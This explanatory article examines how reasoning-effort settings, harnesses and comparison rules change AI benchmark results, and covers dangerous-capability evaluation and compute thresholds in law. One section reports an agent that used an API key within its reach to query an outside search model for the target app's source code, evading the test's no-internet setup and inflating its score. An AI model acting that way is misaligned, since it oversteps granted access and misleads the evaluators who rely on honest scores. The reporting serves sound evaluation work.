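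Sun and colleagues suggest running a task at the lowest effort first and retrying at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. If low effort solves a share p of the tasks and the average costs are c_low and c_high, the expected cost per task is

c_low + (1 − p) × c_high

This is less than c_high whenever p is greater than c_low/c_high. If low effort costs a quarter as much, it only has to solve more than a quarter of the tasks. (The real condition is somewhat stricter, because tasks that fail at low effort tend to be harder and cost more to retry.)

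The median saving compared with always using the highest effort was about a quarter on AIME, just over two fifths on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the method raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Costs rose for four of the eight models, including an 88% rise for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The success rates are less impressive than they look. The method counts a task as solved if either run succeeds, so on the agent tests it could not have scored below a single run at the highest level. A fairer comparison also gives the highest level a second attempt. On DeepSWE, these were Sol's results:

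| First attempt, then retry after failure | Solved (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6 | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8 | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9 | $6.04 |

Escalation gets most of the benefit of two expensive attempts for 63% of the price. But it needs a reliable check, such as a good set of program tests, and many users don't have one. Asking the model to choose its own effort level from the task description didn't solve this, because its choices were not consistently better than random ones.

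### Tasks with little left to gain

As reasoning increases, a score can stay flat, as on HealthBench Hard, or fall. The model may already solve almost every problem it can. It may also lack a fact or misread a picture, and reasoning can't supply what is missing. Longer reasoning can also lead it away from a right answer. These causes call for different remedies, such as a lower reasoning setting for the first and a larger or newer model for the second.

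AIME shows the first cause plainly. Sol at low effort already scores 96.7%, so higher effort has at most 3.3 points to add.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, measured how quickly the returns from reasoning shrink. They divided the gain in percentage points by the ratio of tokens generated with reasoning to tokens generated without it. For GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, the result fell from 8.0 at medium effort to 3.8 at xhigh. On MMLU-Pro, where many questions depend on recall, it fell from 1.3 to 0.3.

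In two cases the score fell at the top setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond between High and Max. That is about three questions, which could easily be chance, and the model gained 2.4 points on HLE between the same settings. GPT-5.2 lost 0.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, between medium and xhigh.

A model can also keep writing long after it has reached its answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) tested six open models by asking for an answer at many points during their reasoning. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after measured accuracy had peaked. On mathematics problems, the share was 78.8%, and accuracy fell by only 1.8 points from the peak to the end of the reasoning. On GPQA, the share was 61.4%, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points.

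The GPQA loss probably overstates what a user could recover by stopping early, because finding the peak requires knowing the right answers. Also, with four options per question, some midway answers will be right by luck.

### Facts that a model has not stored

A model can work out a derivation it has never seen, but it can't work out an obscure date that isn't stored in its parameters. Each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information, and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this limit to estimate the size of models from what they know. The test has 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, chosen so that reasoning can't supply the answers.

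Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.910), so each tenfold increase in size added a similar number of points. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted knowledge better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

This matters for comparisons at equal compute, because two models can use the same compute per token while the one with more total parameters has considerably more knowledge. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar straight line across 28 models using total size. Llama models were above the line and Gemma and Qwen models were below it, so training matters as well.

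Small models recall rare facts much less completely than the best large models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on little-known facts on which verified accounts differ, and counted recall as complete only if a model gave every account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so 5.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.4% for the best model with more than a trillion parameters. Reasoning helped some of the strongest models considerably, but it also led some to settle on one account and omit another that they had given without reasoning.

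Reasoning can, however, help a model retrieve facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that strong models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95 to 98% of the facts it tested. They failed to recall 26 to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11 to 12% with it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, on questions they had to answer from memory, and also found that reasoning gave them access to stored knowledge.

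Higher reasoning effort can be worthwhile on factual questions if the model is large and the facts are fairly well known. A small model is more likely never to have stored the fact. Within the Gemma 3 family, increasing size improved the storage of facts more than their recall, so a larger model and more reasoning partly fix different problems.

### Estimating numbers from memory

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, compared size and effort on questions that mix recall with judgment. They asked models for 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each answer needed a best estimate and a range that the model was 95% sure contained the true value. The table gives the median error of the estimates, as a percentage of the true value:

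| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 82.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 88.8 | 82.7 | 77.8 |

Among the Claude models, reasoning effort makes almost no difference to the error, while moving from Haiku to Opus cuts it by about three quarters. Across all the reasoning models, Hobor and colleagues found no significant trend in error as effort increased.

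OpenAI's models fit that conclusion less well. All three improve with each increase in effort, and GPT-5-mini at high effort has a lower error than GPT-5.2 at low effort. But GPT-4.1, an older non-reasoning model, had an error of 38.7%, about the same as GPT-5.2 at high effort.

The study's comparison is weaker because Hobor and colleagues had to infer each model's size from its place in its developer's product range, and because models declined different questions. Gemini 3 Pro looks more accurate at low effort (15.9% error) than at high effort (20.9%), but at low effort it gave no valid answer to 21.5% of the questions and tended to answer the easier ones.

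More effort didn't fix the ranges either. They contained the true value at most 44% of the time at any setting. More effort did fix the ranges of Claude Opus 5.5 in the heat-conduction experiments, but that model is newer and could check its estimates against measurements, while the models in Hobor's study had only their memory.

### Mazes that a model misreads

Reasoning is equally limited when the model starts from a wrong picture of the problem. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models images of 100 mazes and asked for the exact shortest path, or a statement that no path existed. The table shows how many they solved:

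| Model | None | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 92 | 96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 85 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 49 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 3 | – |

A little reasoning greatly improves the GPT models' scores, while the older Claude models stay close to zero. Where the reasoning is visible, the models all convert the image to a text grid and then try paths one by one. This works only if the grid is right. In one case, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both read an 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10 and then searched the wrong maze.

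To test this explanation, Rodríguez Salgado replaced the image with the correct text grid. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 then solved 80 mazes instead of 2, and Opus 4.7 solved 90 instead of 31. The models could search well enough, so reading the image was the main obstacle.

The flat Claude results are weaker evidence about effort itself, because the setting may have barely changed how much Opus 4.6 reasoned. With reasoning set to "none", it already wrote about 910 tokens per maze, roughly ten times as many as GPT-5.4, and its average response time rose only from 19.8 to 21.3 seconds at low effort. Rodríguez Salgado didn't test the older Claude models at medium effort, reasoning that more search would not help if a model had misread the maze.

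Generation mattered more than size for Claude models. Opus 4.6 did about as badly on the mazes as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, while Opus 4.7 solved over seven times as many as Opus 4.6.

### When longer reasoning leads to a wrong answer

Inverse scaling means that a score falls as a resource grows. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks built to find cases where that resource is reasoning. In the simplest example, a person has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are particular varieties. The model has to say how many fruits there are, and the correct answer is 2.

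The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" setup, the prompt asked for a given amount of reasoning. In the "natural" setup, each model answered every question five times without a stated budget, and the researchers ranked the answers by length.

With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both setups. When the questions included irrelevant Python code instead of misleading numbers, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. In their reasoning traces, the models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details. The misleading numbers mostly did not affect OpenAI's o3, and with the Python code, asking it for more reasoning raised its accuracy.

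o3 had more trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One describes the birthday paradox, about the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then merely asks how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant sentences made o3 more accurate, apparently because it no longer recognized the puzzle and answered the actual question.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely prevented this.

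A serious weakness of the natural setup is that confusion might cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, as a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* pointed out. The results for DeepSeek's R1 fit that objection. On fruit questions with five distractions, R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest, but there was no such fall when the prompt set the amount of reasoning.

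On logic puzzles, Opus 4's longer answers were less accurate in the natural setup, but when the prompt asked for more reasoning, its accuracy rose, dipped and recovered. The controlled results for Opus 4 on the counting questions are therefore better evidence that extra reasoning can itself cause errors. That effect seems to require misleading material, since accuracy held up on standard arithmetic tests.

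Forcing a model to continue has less consistent effects. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small open models by inserting the word "Wait" whenever they were about to stop before a minimum length. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% with 6,000 reasoning tokens, 53.3% with 10,000, 73.3% with 20,000 and 66.7% with 24,000. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so much of this variation may be noise. Dividing the 24,000 tokens among three attempts and a final call that combined them gave 80.0%, but the same division did not help a weaker DeepSeek model.

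*Lost in the Noise* (2026) supports the role of distractions, although it uses different tasks. Like Gema and colleagues, the researchers ranked five answers per question by length. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two tests and more accurate on two others. When the researchers added misleading passages, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every test. The objection about confusion applies here too, because the researchers did not control the length of the answers.

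*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) avoids that problem by switching reasoning on and off. Its tasks contain reference text with stray instructions that the model should ignore. Reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters and helped only larger mixture-of-experts models. With reasoning off, however, the larger Qwen3 models were more likely than the smaller ones to be distracted by the stray instructions.

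Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends xhigh effort for most programming work and warns that max is "more prone to overthinking".

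## How to compare models fairly

A model's score can rise, stay flat or fall as its effort increases, so a comparison between two models depends on the settings the tester picks for each. Testers usually aim for equal conditions. They may give both models the same effort label, number of tokens, amount of computation, cost or time, or they may run each model at its best setting. These rules can produce different rankings from the same data.

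### The Ruby on Rails coding test

Ruby on Rails is a framework for building web applications. In September 2026 Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, reported how 11 models did on 20 requests for new features in Fizzy, an existing Rails application. Each model made three attempts at each request, or 60 runs in total, at its developer's default effort and then again at the highest effort level tested. These are the nine models with two sets of runs:

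| Model | Effort levels | Runs solved (%) | Cost per run | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium → max | 35 → 53 | $2.50 → $6.63 | 9 → 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high → max | 32 → 32 | $9.13 → $19.10 | 23 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high → max | 25 → 32 | $9.85 → $15.03 | 24 → 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium → max | 18 → 28 | $0.75 → $3.68 | 11 → 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium → max | 0 → 27 | $0.03 → $0.49 | 3 → 19 |
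| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium → high | 28 → 23 | $2.92 → $3.18 | 27 → 25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium → max | 10 → 20 | $2.63 → $13.03 | 12 → 20 |
| Grok 4.6 | high → xhigh | 15 → 17 | $4.23 → $6.58 | 17 → 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | high → max | 12 → 17 | $0.38 → $0.55 | 27 → 39 |

The other two, GLM 5.3 Flash (15%) and Kimi K3 (13%), run at max by default and so have only one result each.

Luna changed the most between medium and max effort. At medium, it took 19 steps per run and solved nothing. At max, it took 90 steps per run, ran the application's own tests five times as often, and succeeded in 16 of 60 runs.

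### Same label, same tokens, same computation

Comparing models from different developers at the same effort label is not very informative, though it is easy, because each developer trains its levels differently. On the Rails test, going from the default to the top level increased the reasoning per step by a factor of 3 to 8 for OpenAI's models, but by about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. A comparison at "max" therefore favours the developer whose top label adds the most reasoning. Some models also have no "max" level, so the Rails team ran Gemini at high and Grok at xhigh in its "max" round.

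Comparing models at their default effort levels is more practical, because it shows what people get if they never change the setting. At the defaults, Astra and Fable are nearly tied, with 21 and 19 solved runs, and Luna is last of the 11 models. At the top levels, Astra leads Fable by 13 runs, and Luna rises to fifth, one run behind Sol.

An equal token budget tests how well each model performs with the same amount of text. Outsiders can usually apply this rule, because providers charge by the token and report the count even when they hide the reasoning. It favours larger models, since each of their tokens takes more computation, and a tight budget also favours models that stop early. Developers also split text into tokens in different ways, so the unit differs slightly between models. For agents, the tester also has to specify whether the budget includes input, which can be most of the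 total.

The Rails results above don't include token counts, but cost gives a rough estimate for two of the models. Willison notes that Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same list prices, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At default settings, Fable cost 3.7 times as much per run as Astra, so it must have used far more tokens, though the exact ratio also depends on discounts for input that the provider has stored from an earlier step. Their spending is closest when Astra runs at max ($6.63) and Fable at its default ($9.13). On roughly equal tokens, Astra leads by 53% to 32%, although the two looked about equally good at default settings.

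Equal computation is the right rule for a researcher who wants to know whether hardware is better used for more parameters or more reasoning. By the formula 2 × N × T, a small model can write more tokens within the same limit. A small budget tends to favour small models, because a large one may run out before it reaches an answer. Outsiders can apply this rule to open-weight models, whose active parameter counts are public, but not to Astra, Fable or Luna. If an outsider describes a comparison of such models as "compute-matched", it has actually matched tokens or money.

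### Same cost, same time, each model at its best

Comparing models at equal cost is the most useful rule for buyers, and they can apply it using their own bills. Among the nine models in the table, the best choice for up to $1 per run is Luna at max, which scores 27%. For up to $3, it is Astra at medium, with 35%, and for up to $7, it is Astra at max, with 53%. No model in the table scores higher at any price. Luna ranks last at default settings and fifth at top settings, but first when spending is limited to $1 per run.

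The rule favours whichever company charges the least, and a company can change its price without changing the model, as OpenAI did with Luna. If OpenAI charged five times as much for Luna as it did during the Rails test, a run at max would cost about $2.45. That is almost the same as the cost of a run of Astra at medium, which solved more. Price is a better guide to computation for open-weight models, because the companies that host them compete. A cost comparison should give the date of the prices.

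Cost per success, the total bill divided by the number of solved runs, doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Luna at max cost about $1.80 per success and Astra at max about $12.40, but Astra solved twice as many runs. Luna's lower cost per success is little use to someone with a request Luna can't handle.

Comparing models at equal time is useful to someone waiting for a result. With a limit of 24 minutes on the median run, Astra at max scores highest (53%), followed by Fable at default (32%), Luna at max (27%) and Opus at default (25%). With a limit of 12 minutes, Astra still leads with 35%, but Luna's only setting that fast solved nothing. Anyone can measure time, though it depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is as well as on the model. Comparing at equal time also favours systems that run several agents in parallel, since they use more computation in the same time.

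The last rule compares each model at its best setting, regardless of cost. It measures the most a model can do, and it favours developers that offer a very high top level. On the Rails test, the results differ little from the comparison at the top levels. Gemini moves from 23% back to 28%, which ties it with Sol.

Picking the best result also rewards luck. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of runs at every setting. A score from 60 independent runs has a standard error of about 6 points, so the better of two scores is on average about 3 points too high, and the best of six about 7 points too high. A model with more effort levels gets more chances at a lucky score. To avoid this, a tester can choose the best setting on one set of tasks and report that setting's score on another.

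### How much difference does size make?

On the Rails test, the gap between Luna and the larger Sol depends almost entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Sol (%) | Luna (%) | Sol's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at default (medium) | 18 | 0 | +18 |
| Both at max | 28 | 27 | +2 |
| At most $1 per run | 18 (medium) | 27 (max) | −8 |
| Median of at most 20 minutes | 18 (medium) | 27 (max) | −8 |

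The two models are practically equal at max effort, but someone who saw only the default results would conclude that the smaller one can't do this work. Under a limit on cost or time, the smaller model is ahead. The Rails team didn't test Sol's effort levels between medium and max, which might have narrowed that gap.

The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) reports a first round in August with 21 smaller Rails tasks, of which Luna solved 73% and Sol 84% at the same default setting. So Luna's zero in September came from low effort combined with long tasks, and either one alone would have given a very different result.

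### Sixty runs on twenty tasks

The standard error of about 6 points assumes 60 independent runs, but three attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would effectively be only 20 results, and the standard error would be about 10 points. The actual standard error for the Rails test is somewhere between these two figures.

Luna's improvement holds up even on the cautious view, which counts requests rather than runs. Its 16 successes must come from at least six of the 20 requests, because each request was run only three times, and none of the 20 got worse. If effort made no difference, six changes would all be in the same direction one time in 32.

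Astra's gain of 11 runs is about two standard errors if the runs are independent and less if they are not, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Sol's gain of six runs, Opus's gain of four and Gemini's loss of three could all easily be chance. Gemini's losses were all on requests it had solved in two of three attempts at medium effort.

Fable scored 32% at both its default and max effort, but those scores alone are compatible with a gain or a loss of more than 10 points. The individual runs are better evidence that more effort didn't fix Fable's mistakes. Kryukov and colleagues found that it failed the same requests on the same checks at both settings, although max effort doubled its time and cost.

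The test's time and cost limits also affected some models more than others. Two of Fable's runs at max effort reached the 90-minute limit, and three of Muse Spark's reached the $60 limit. So few runs can't change the ranking much here, but their number should be reported with the score, because a run that failed at the limit might have succeeded with a higher limit.

### When an agent gets around the test

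In the first round at max effort, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 37% of its runs, which would have put it second behind Astra. The test environment had no internet access apart from the agent's connection to its own model, but the agent could access the key for that connection. In 22 of 60 runs, it used the key to ask another company's web-search model for Fizzy's source code. Those runs produced 14 of its 22 successes. After the Rails team hid the key and repeated the test, DeepSeek scored 17%.

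The team then rechecked all 2,300 runs it had recorded and found no other model that had tried this. In *The Agents on Rails Files*, Dementyev, Petrov and Turner (2026) describe the software they built to run the test and say that fairness requires both identical conditions and an environment that agents can't escape. All 11 models had the same key within reach, so the conditions were in a sense identical, but only one model's score was inflated.

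The review also found a grading mistake. Before checking a run, the software restored the application's original tests. This was fair on the small tasks of the first round. But a programmer adding a new feature normally updates the tests too, and the original tests then failed even when the feature was finished. The team regraded every run in the September round.

The current leaderboard, on Ruby on Rails' *Rails is built for AI* page, uses another scoring method. A run that passes all required checks can earn partial credit for optional ones, and the score is an average over tasks. So its percentages don't mean the same thing as the shares of solved runs above.

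### Two settings that tripled a score

An honest, correctly graded test can still mislead if the harness handles a model's memory badly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. Models score higher when they need fewer actions relative to people. The official harness was kept simple so that every model would face the same conditions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in it.

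OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of this to two features of the harness. The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost its early observations.

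OpenAI kept the reasoning between moves and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, where the model summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score at max effort rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The parameters and the effort label stayed the same, so all of the improvement came from the harness. Although OpenAI benefits from a higher score and recommends comparing models with settings like those in its own products, its explanation is convincing because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view. Deleting that reasoning also makes higher effort less valuable, since the model reasons at length on every move and then loses the result.

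The organisation behind the benchmark ran a similar comparison on GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on its semi-private games at six effort levels in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
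|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Going from low to max effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter, because Astra solves nearly everything there at any effort level. Testing effort with only one of these harnesses would suggest either that it is decisive or that it hardly matters.

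The costs are surprising as well. In both harnesses, max was the cheapest setting, probably because better plans led to fewer moves.

When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement, but of 55 points instead of 92.

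ARC Prize argues that its Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while its Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer designed for it. It now publishes both scores, with labels, which seems like the best solution. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a customer who will use OpenAI's own service. The Standard score is fairer for comparing companies, although it puts models trained to rely on retained reasoning at a disadvantage.

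Like the Standard harness, the Rails test ran every model with one simple agent, which had a single command-line tool. Claude or GPT models might do better in their developers' own coding programs, and one might gain more than the other.

### An early disagreement over o3-mini

The same kind of problem had already come up on FrontierMath in early 2025. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the public version of o3-mini at high effort and got 11%.

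Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more inference compute or a different subset of the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had seen the reasoning traces from the high-scoring run. He said that they were extremely long and that the model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack. He was also fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from the model.

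Longer reasoning is therefore a likely cause, though nobody has shown how much of the 21-point gap it explains. The internal model might also have differed from the public one. Both results were labeled o3-mini "high", and both could be correct.

For an ordinary user of o3-mini, Epoch AI's 11% was probably a better guide than the 32%, which would have led them to expect too much. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, reported that the model couldn't solve a single recent Olympiad problem in the normal chat interface. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, because the Olympiad requires proofs while FrontierMath asks for answers that a program can check.

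### Listing every effort level separately

Artificial Analysis publishes enough data for readers to choose their own rule for comparing models. It lists each effort level of a model separately, with its score, token use, cost and speed, and plots scores against cost, time and tokens. In the entry *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, for example, the model scores 58 on the Intelligence Index. It wrote 260 million output tokens, compared with a median of 88 million for similar models, and cost $5.98 per task, or $8,708 for the whole run.

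At the listed price of $20 per million, 260 million output tokens cost $5,200, about 60% of the bill. The rest must be mostly input tokens, which a chart of output tokens leaves out. This is a good reason to publish both token counts and cost.

Artificial Analysis tests models under different token limits. According to its methodology, reasoning models can write as much as their developers allow, while models without reasoning can write up to 16,384 tokens. Some agent tasks also limit the number of steps. Artificial Analysis uses the provider's token counts where it can. It calculates cost using typical discounts for stored input rather than the discount that applied on the day of the test, which brings the result closer to what a regular customer would pay.

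With these entries, readers can compare models at similar cost, time or output length, or compare each model at its best effort level. They can't compare models at equal computation when the models' sizes are undisclosed. Readers also need to check the index version. The Opus 5.5 entry uses version 4.3.2, which has ten tests, while the current methodology describes version 5.0.1, which has nine, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be ranked together.

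Other leaderboards have also started to show effort levels. The Rails leaderboard gives the effort level in each row, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws a line connecting each model's results at different levels.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Governments and developers also use benchmark scores to decide whether a model needs safeguards before release. In these decisions, underestimating a model's abilities can be worse than ranking models unfairly. A model that fails to break into a test system within a million tokens might succeed within 50 million, and an attacker can pay for the extra tokens.

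McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recommend that evaluators report a curve of scores over a range of inference compute instead of a score at one budget. They also recommend documenting the details of the test, such as repeated submissions and feedback, and treating them as part of the result. To track progress over time, they recommend comparing models at the same budgets across a wide range, because newer models gain more from large budgets on some tests.

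Both ends of the curve are useful for safety. The high end indicates what a well-funded group could do with the model, and the low end indicates what almost anyone could do.

One set of runs is enough to plot a curve of score against token budget. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run a large budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first reached its best score. For tests with right and wrong answers, the score at any smaller budget t is the share of runs that had succeeded by t tokens. This could slightly underestimate scores at small budgets, because a model told that its budget was small might work differently.

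They also checked whether the budget was large enough by calculating the slope at the end of the curve:

slope at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, based on the last doubling. If a score rises from 60% to 63% when the budget doubles to its limit, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the slope is below 1, or a gain of less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. On the institute's hacking exercises, all ten models had slopes above 1 at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this large budget was too small to measure the most that the models could do.

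A model's curve can also flatten for different reasons. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had both stopped improving by the time they had used 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos had already completed most of the steps.

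### Are very large budgets worth it?

Price is the obvious objection to testing models at many effort levels. The ARC Prize results for Astra, with six effort levels in two harnesses, cost about $360,000 in total for one model on one benchmark. An academic group can't afford that, and even a government institute can't afford it for every new release.

Much of that expense is avoidable. If an evaluator records how many tokens each successful run used, one set of runs is enough to plot success rate against token budget. The evaluator can also extend only the runs that fail, and stop when more tokens add few successes. An evaluator short of money could run a single large-budget test on the abilities that matter most for safety and use ordinary budgets for the rest. A score at a low budget is a lower bound on a model's ability, and a small evaluator shouldn't present it as the limit.

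Few real users run models at extreme budgets, so the cost and time rules are more relevant to a customer choosing a coding assistant. Scores at extreme budgets matter much more for safety, because a single successful attack can do great harm and the attacker only has to pay for that one task.

An extreme test can still have unrealistic conditions. McFadyen and colleagues consider it realistic to tell a model whether its answer is right when a checker already exists, as with programs and formal proofs. They consider it less realistic for open-ended questions. Such feedback suits hacking exercises because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Someone who asks for a medical opinion gets no such signal, so a score achieved with feedback would overstate the model's usefulness to them.

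Even high budgets may not show everything a model can do. The institute used one simple harness for every model, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much a better harness can improve performance. McFadyen and colleagues therefore describe their own results as a conservative lower bound.

### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act places additional duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a revenue threshold. These laws treat training compute as a rough measure of ability, but it is a less reliable measure when models can also get better results by using more compute at inference.

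*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. With 10,000 times as much inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷. This is consistent with an Epoch AI estimate, which Ord cites, that ten times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the training compute. Four tenfold increases in inference compute would then be worth 81 to 10,000 times the training compute, and Ord's example uses 1,000.

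This would matter mainly for a few important tasks, as a rough calculation shows. An answer of 40,000 tokens from a model with 20 billion active parameters takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. An answer with 10,000 times as many tokens would take 1.6 × 10¹⁹, only one part in 60,000 of the training compute, but at $20 per million tokens it would cost about $8,000. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but a group trying to develop a weapon might.

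The 10,000-fold example is an illustration that nobody has measured. Ord notes that the gains from inference often level off after a few factors of ten, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. Similarly, in the experiments with small models, extra attempts hardly helped on questions that a model almost never solved. A model below the threshold could probably match a larger one on only some tasks.

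For these reasons Ord doesn't think governments should abandon the thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be above them. But a regulator shouldn't assess a model only by how it answers without reasoning. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute.

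Ord also considers two changes to the rules. The first is to add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to reason at length. This would cover more of the relevant models, but it would complicate the rule and make it less clear, when clarity is the main advantage of a threshold. The second is to base oversight on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord thinks the EU could do this under its existing law, but California could not under SB 53.

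A rule based on tests would have to specify the token budget and harness precisely to be enforceable. Otherwise, a developer could keep a model below the rule's threshold by testing it with few tokens or with a harness that deletes its reasoning. The rule would have to include the institute's recommendations, at least for the abilities that regulators worry about most.

Tests of released products also don't cover the systems a company uses internally. Ord points out that a company can run a model internally with far more inference compute than it sells to any customer, and use the results to train the next model. The EU's duties apply only when a model reaches the European market, so outsiders might not know how capable the company's best internal system is.

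### What a score report should include

A reader can't choose between the rules for equal conditions unless the report provides the necessary information. At a minimum, a published score needs:

- the exact model version, the service that ran it, the date and the effort level
- the benchmark version, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task
- how the score combines those runs, such as pass@1 or pass@k, and its margin of error
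- the harness, the tools, any internet access, and whether the model's reasoning carries over between steps
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and money, and how many runs reached them
- how many submissions the model could make and what feedback it received
- the average input tokens, output tokens, time and cost per task, with the date of the prices
- the score at a second effort level or budget, or preferably a whole curve

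Most of this fits into a few lines. For one of the Rails results, they would read: "In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna at max effort had a pass@1 of 27% (standard error 6 to 10 points) on 20 feature requests, with three runs each. It had one command-line tool, no internet access, and limits of 90 minutes and $60 per run. The median time was 19 minutes and the average cost was $0.49. At medium effort, it scored 0%."
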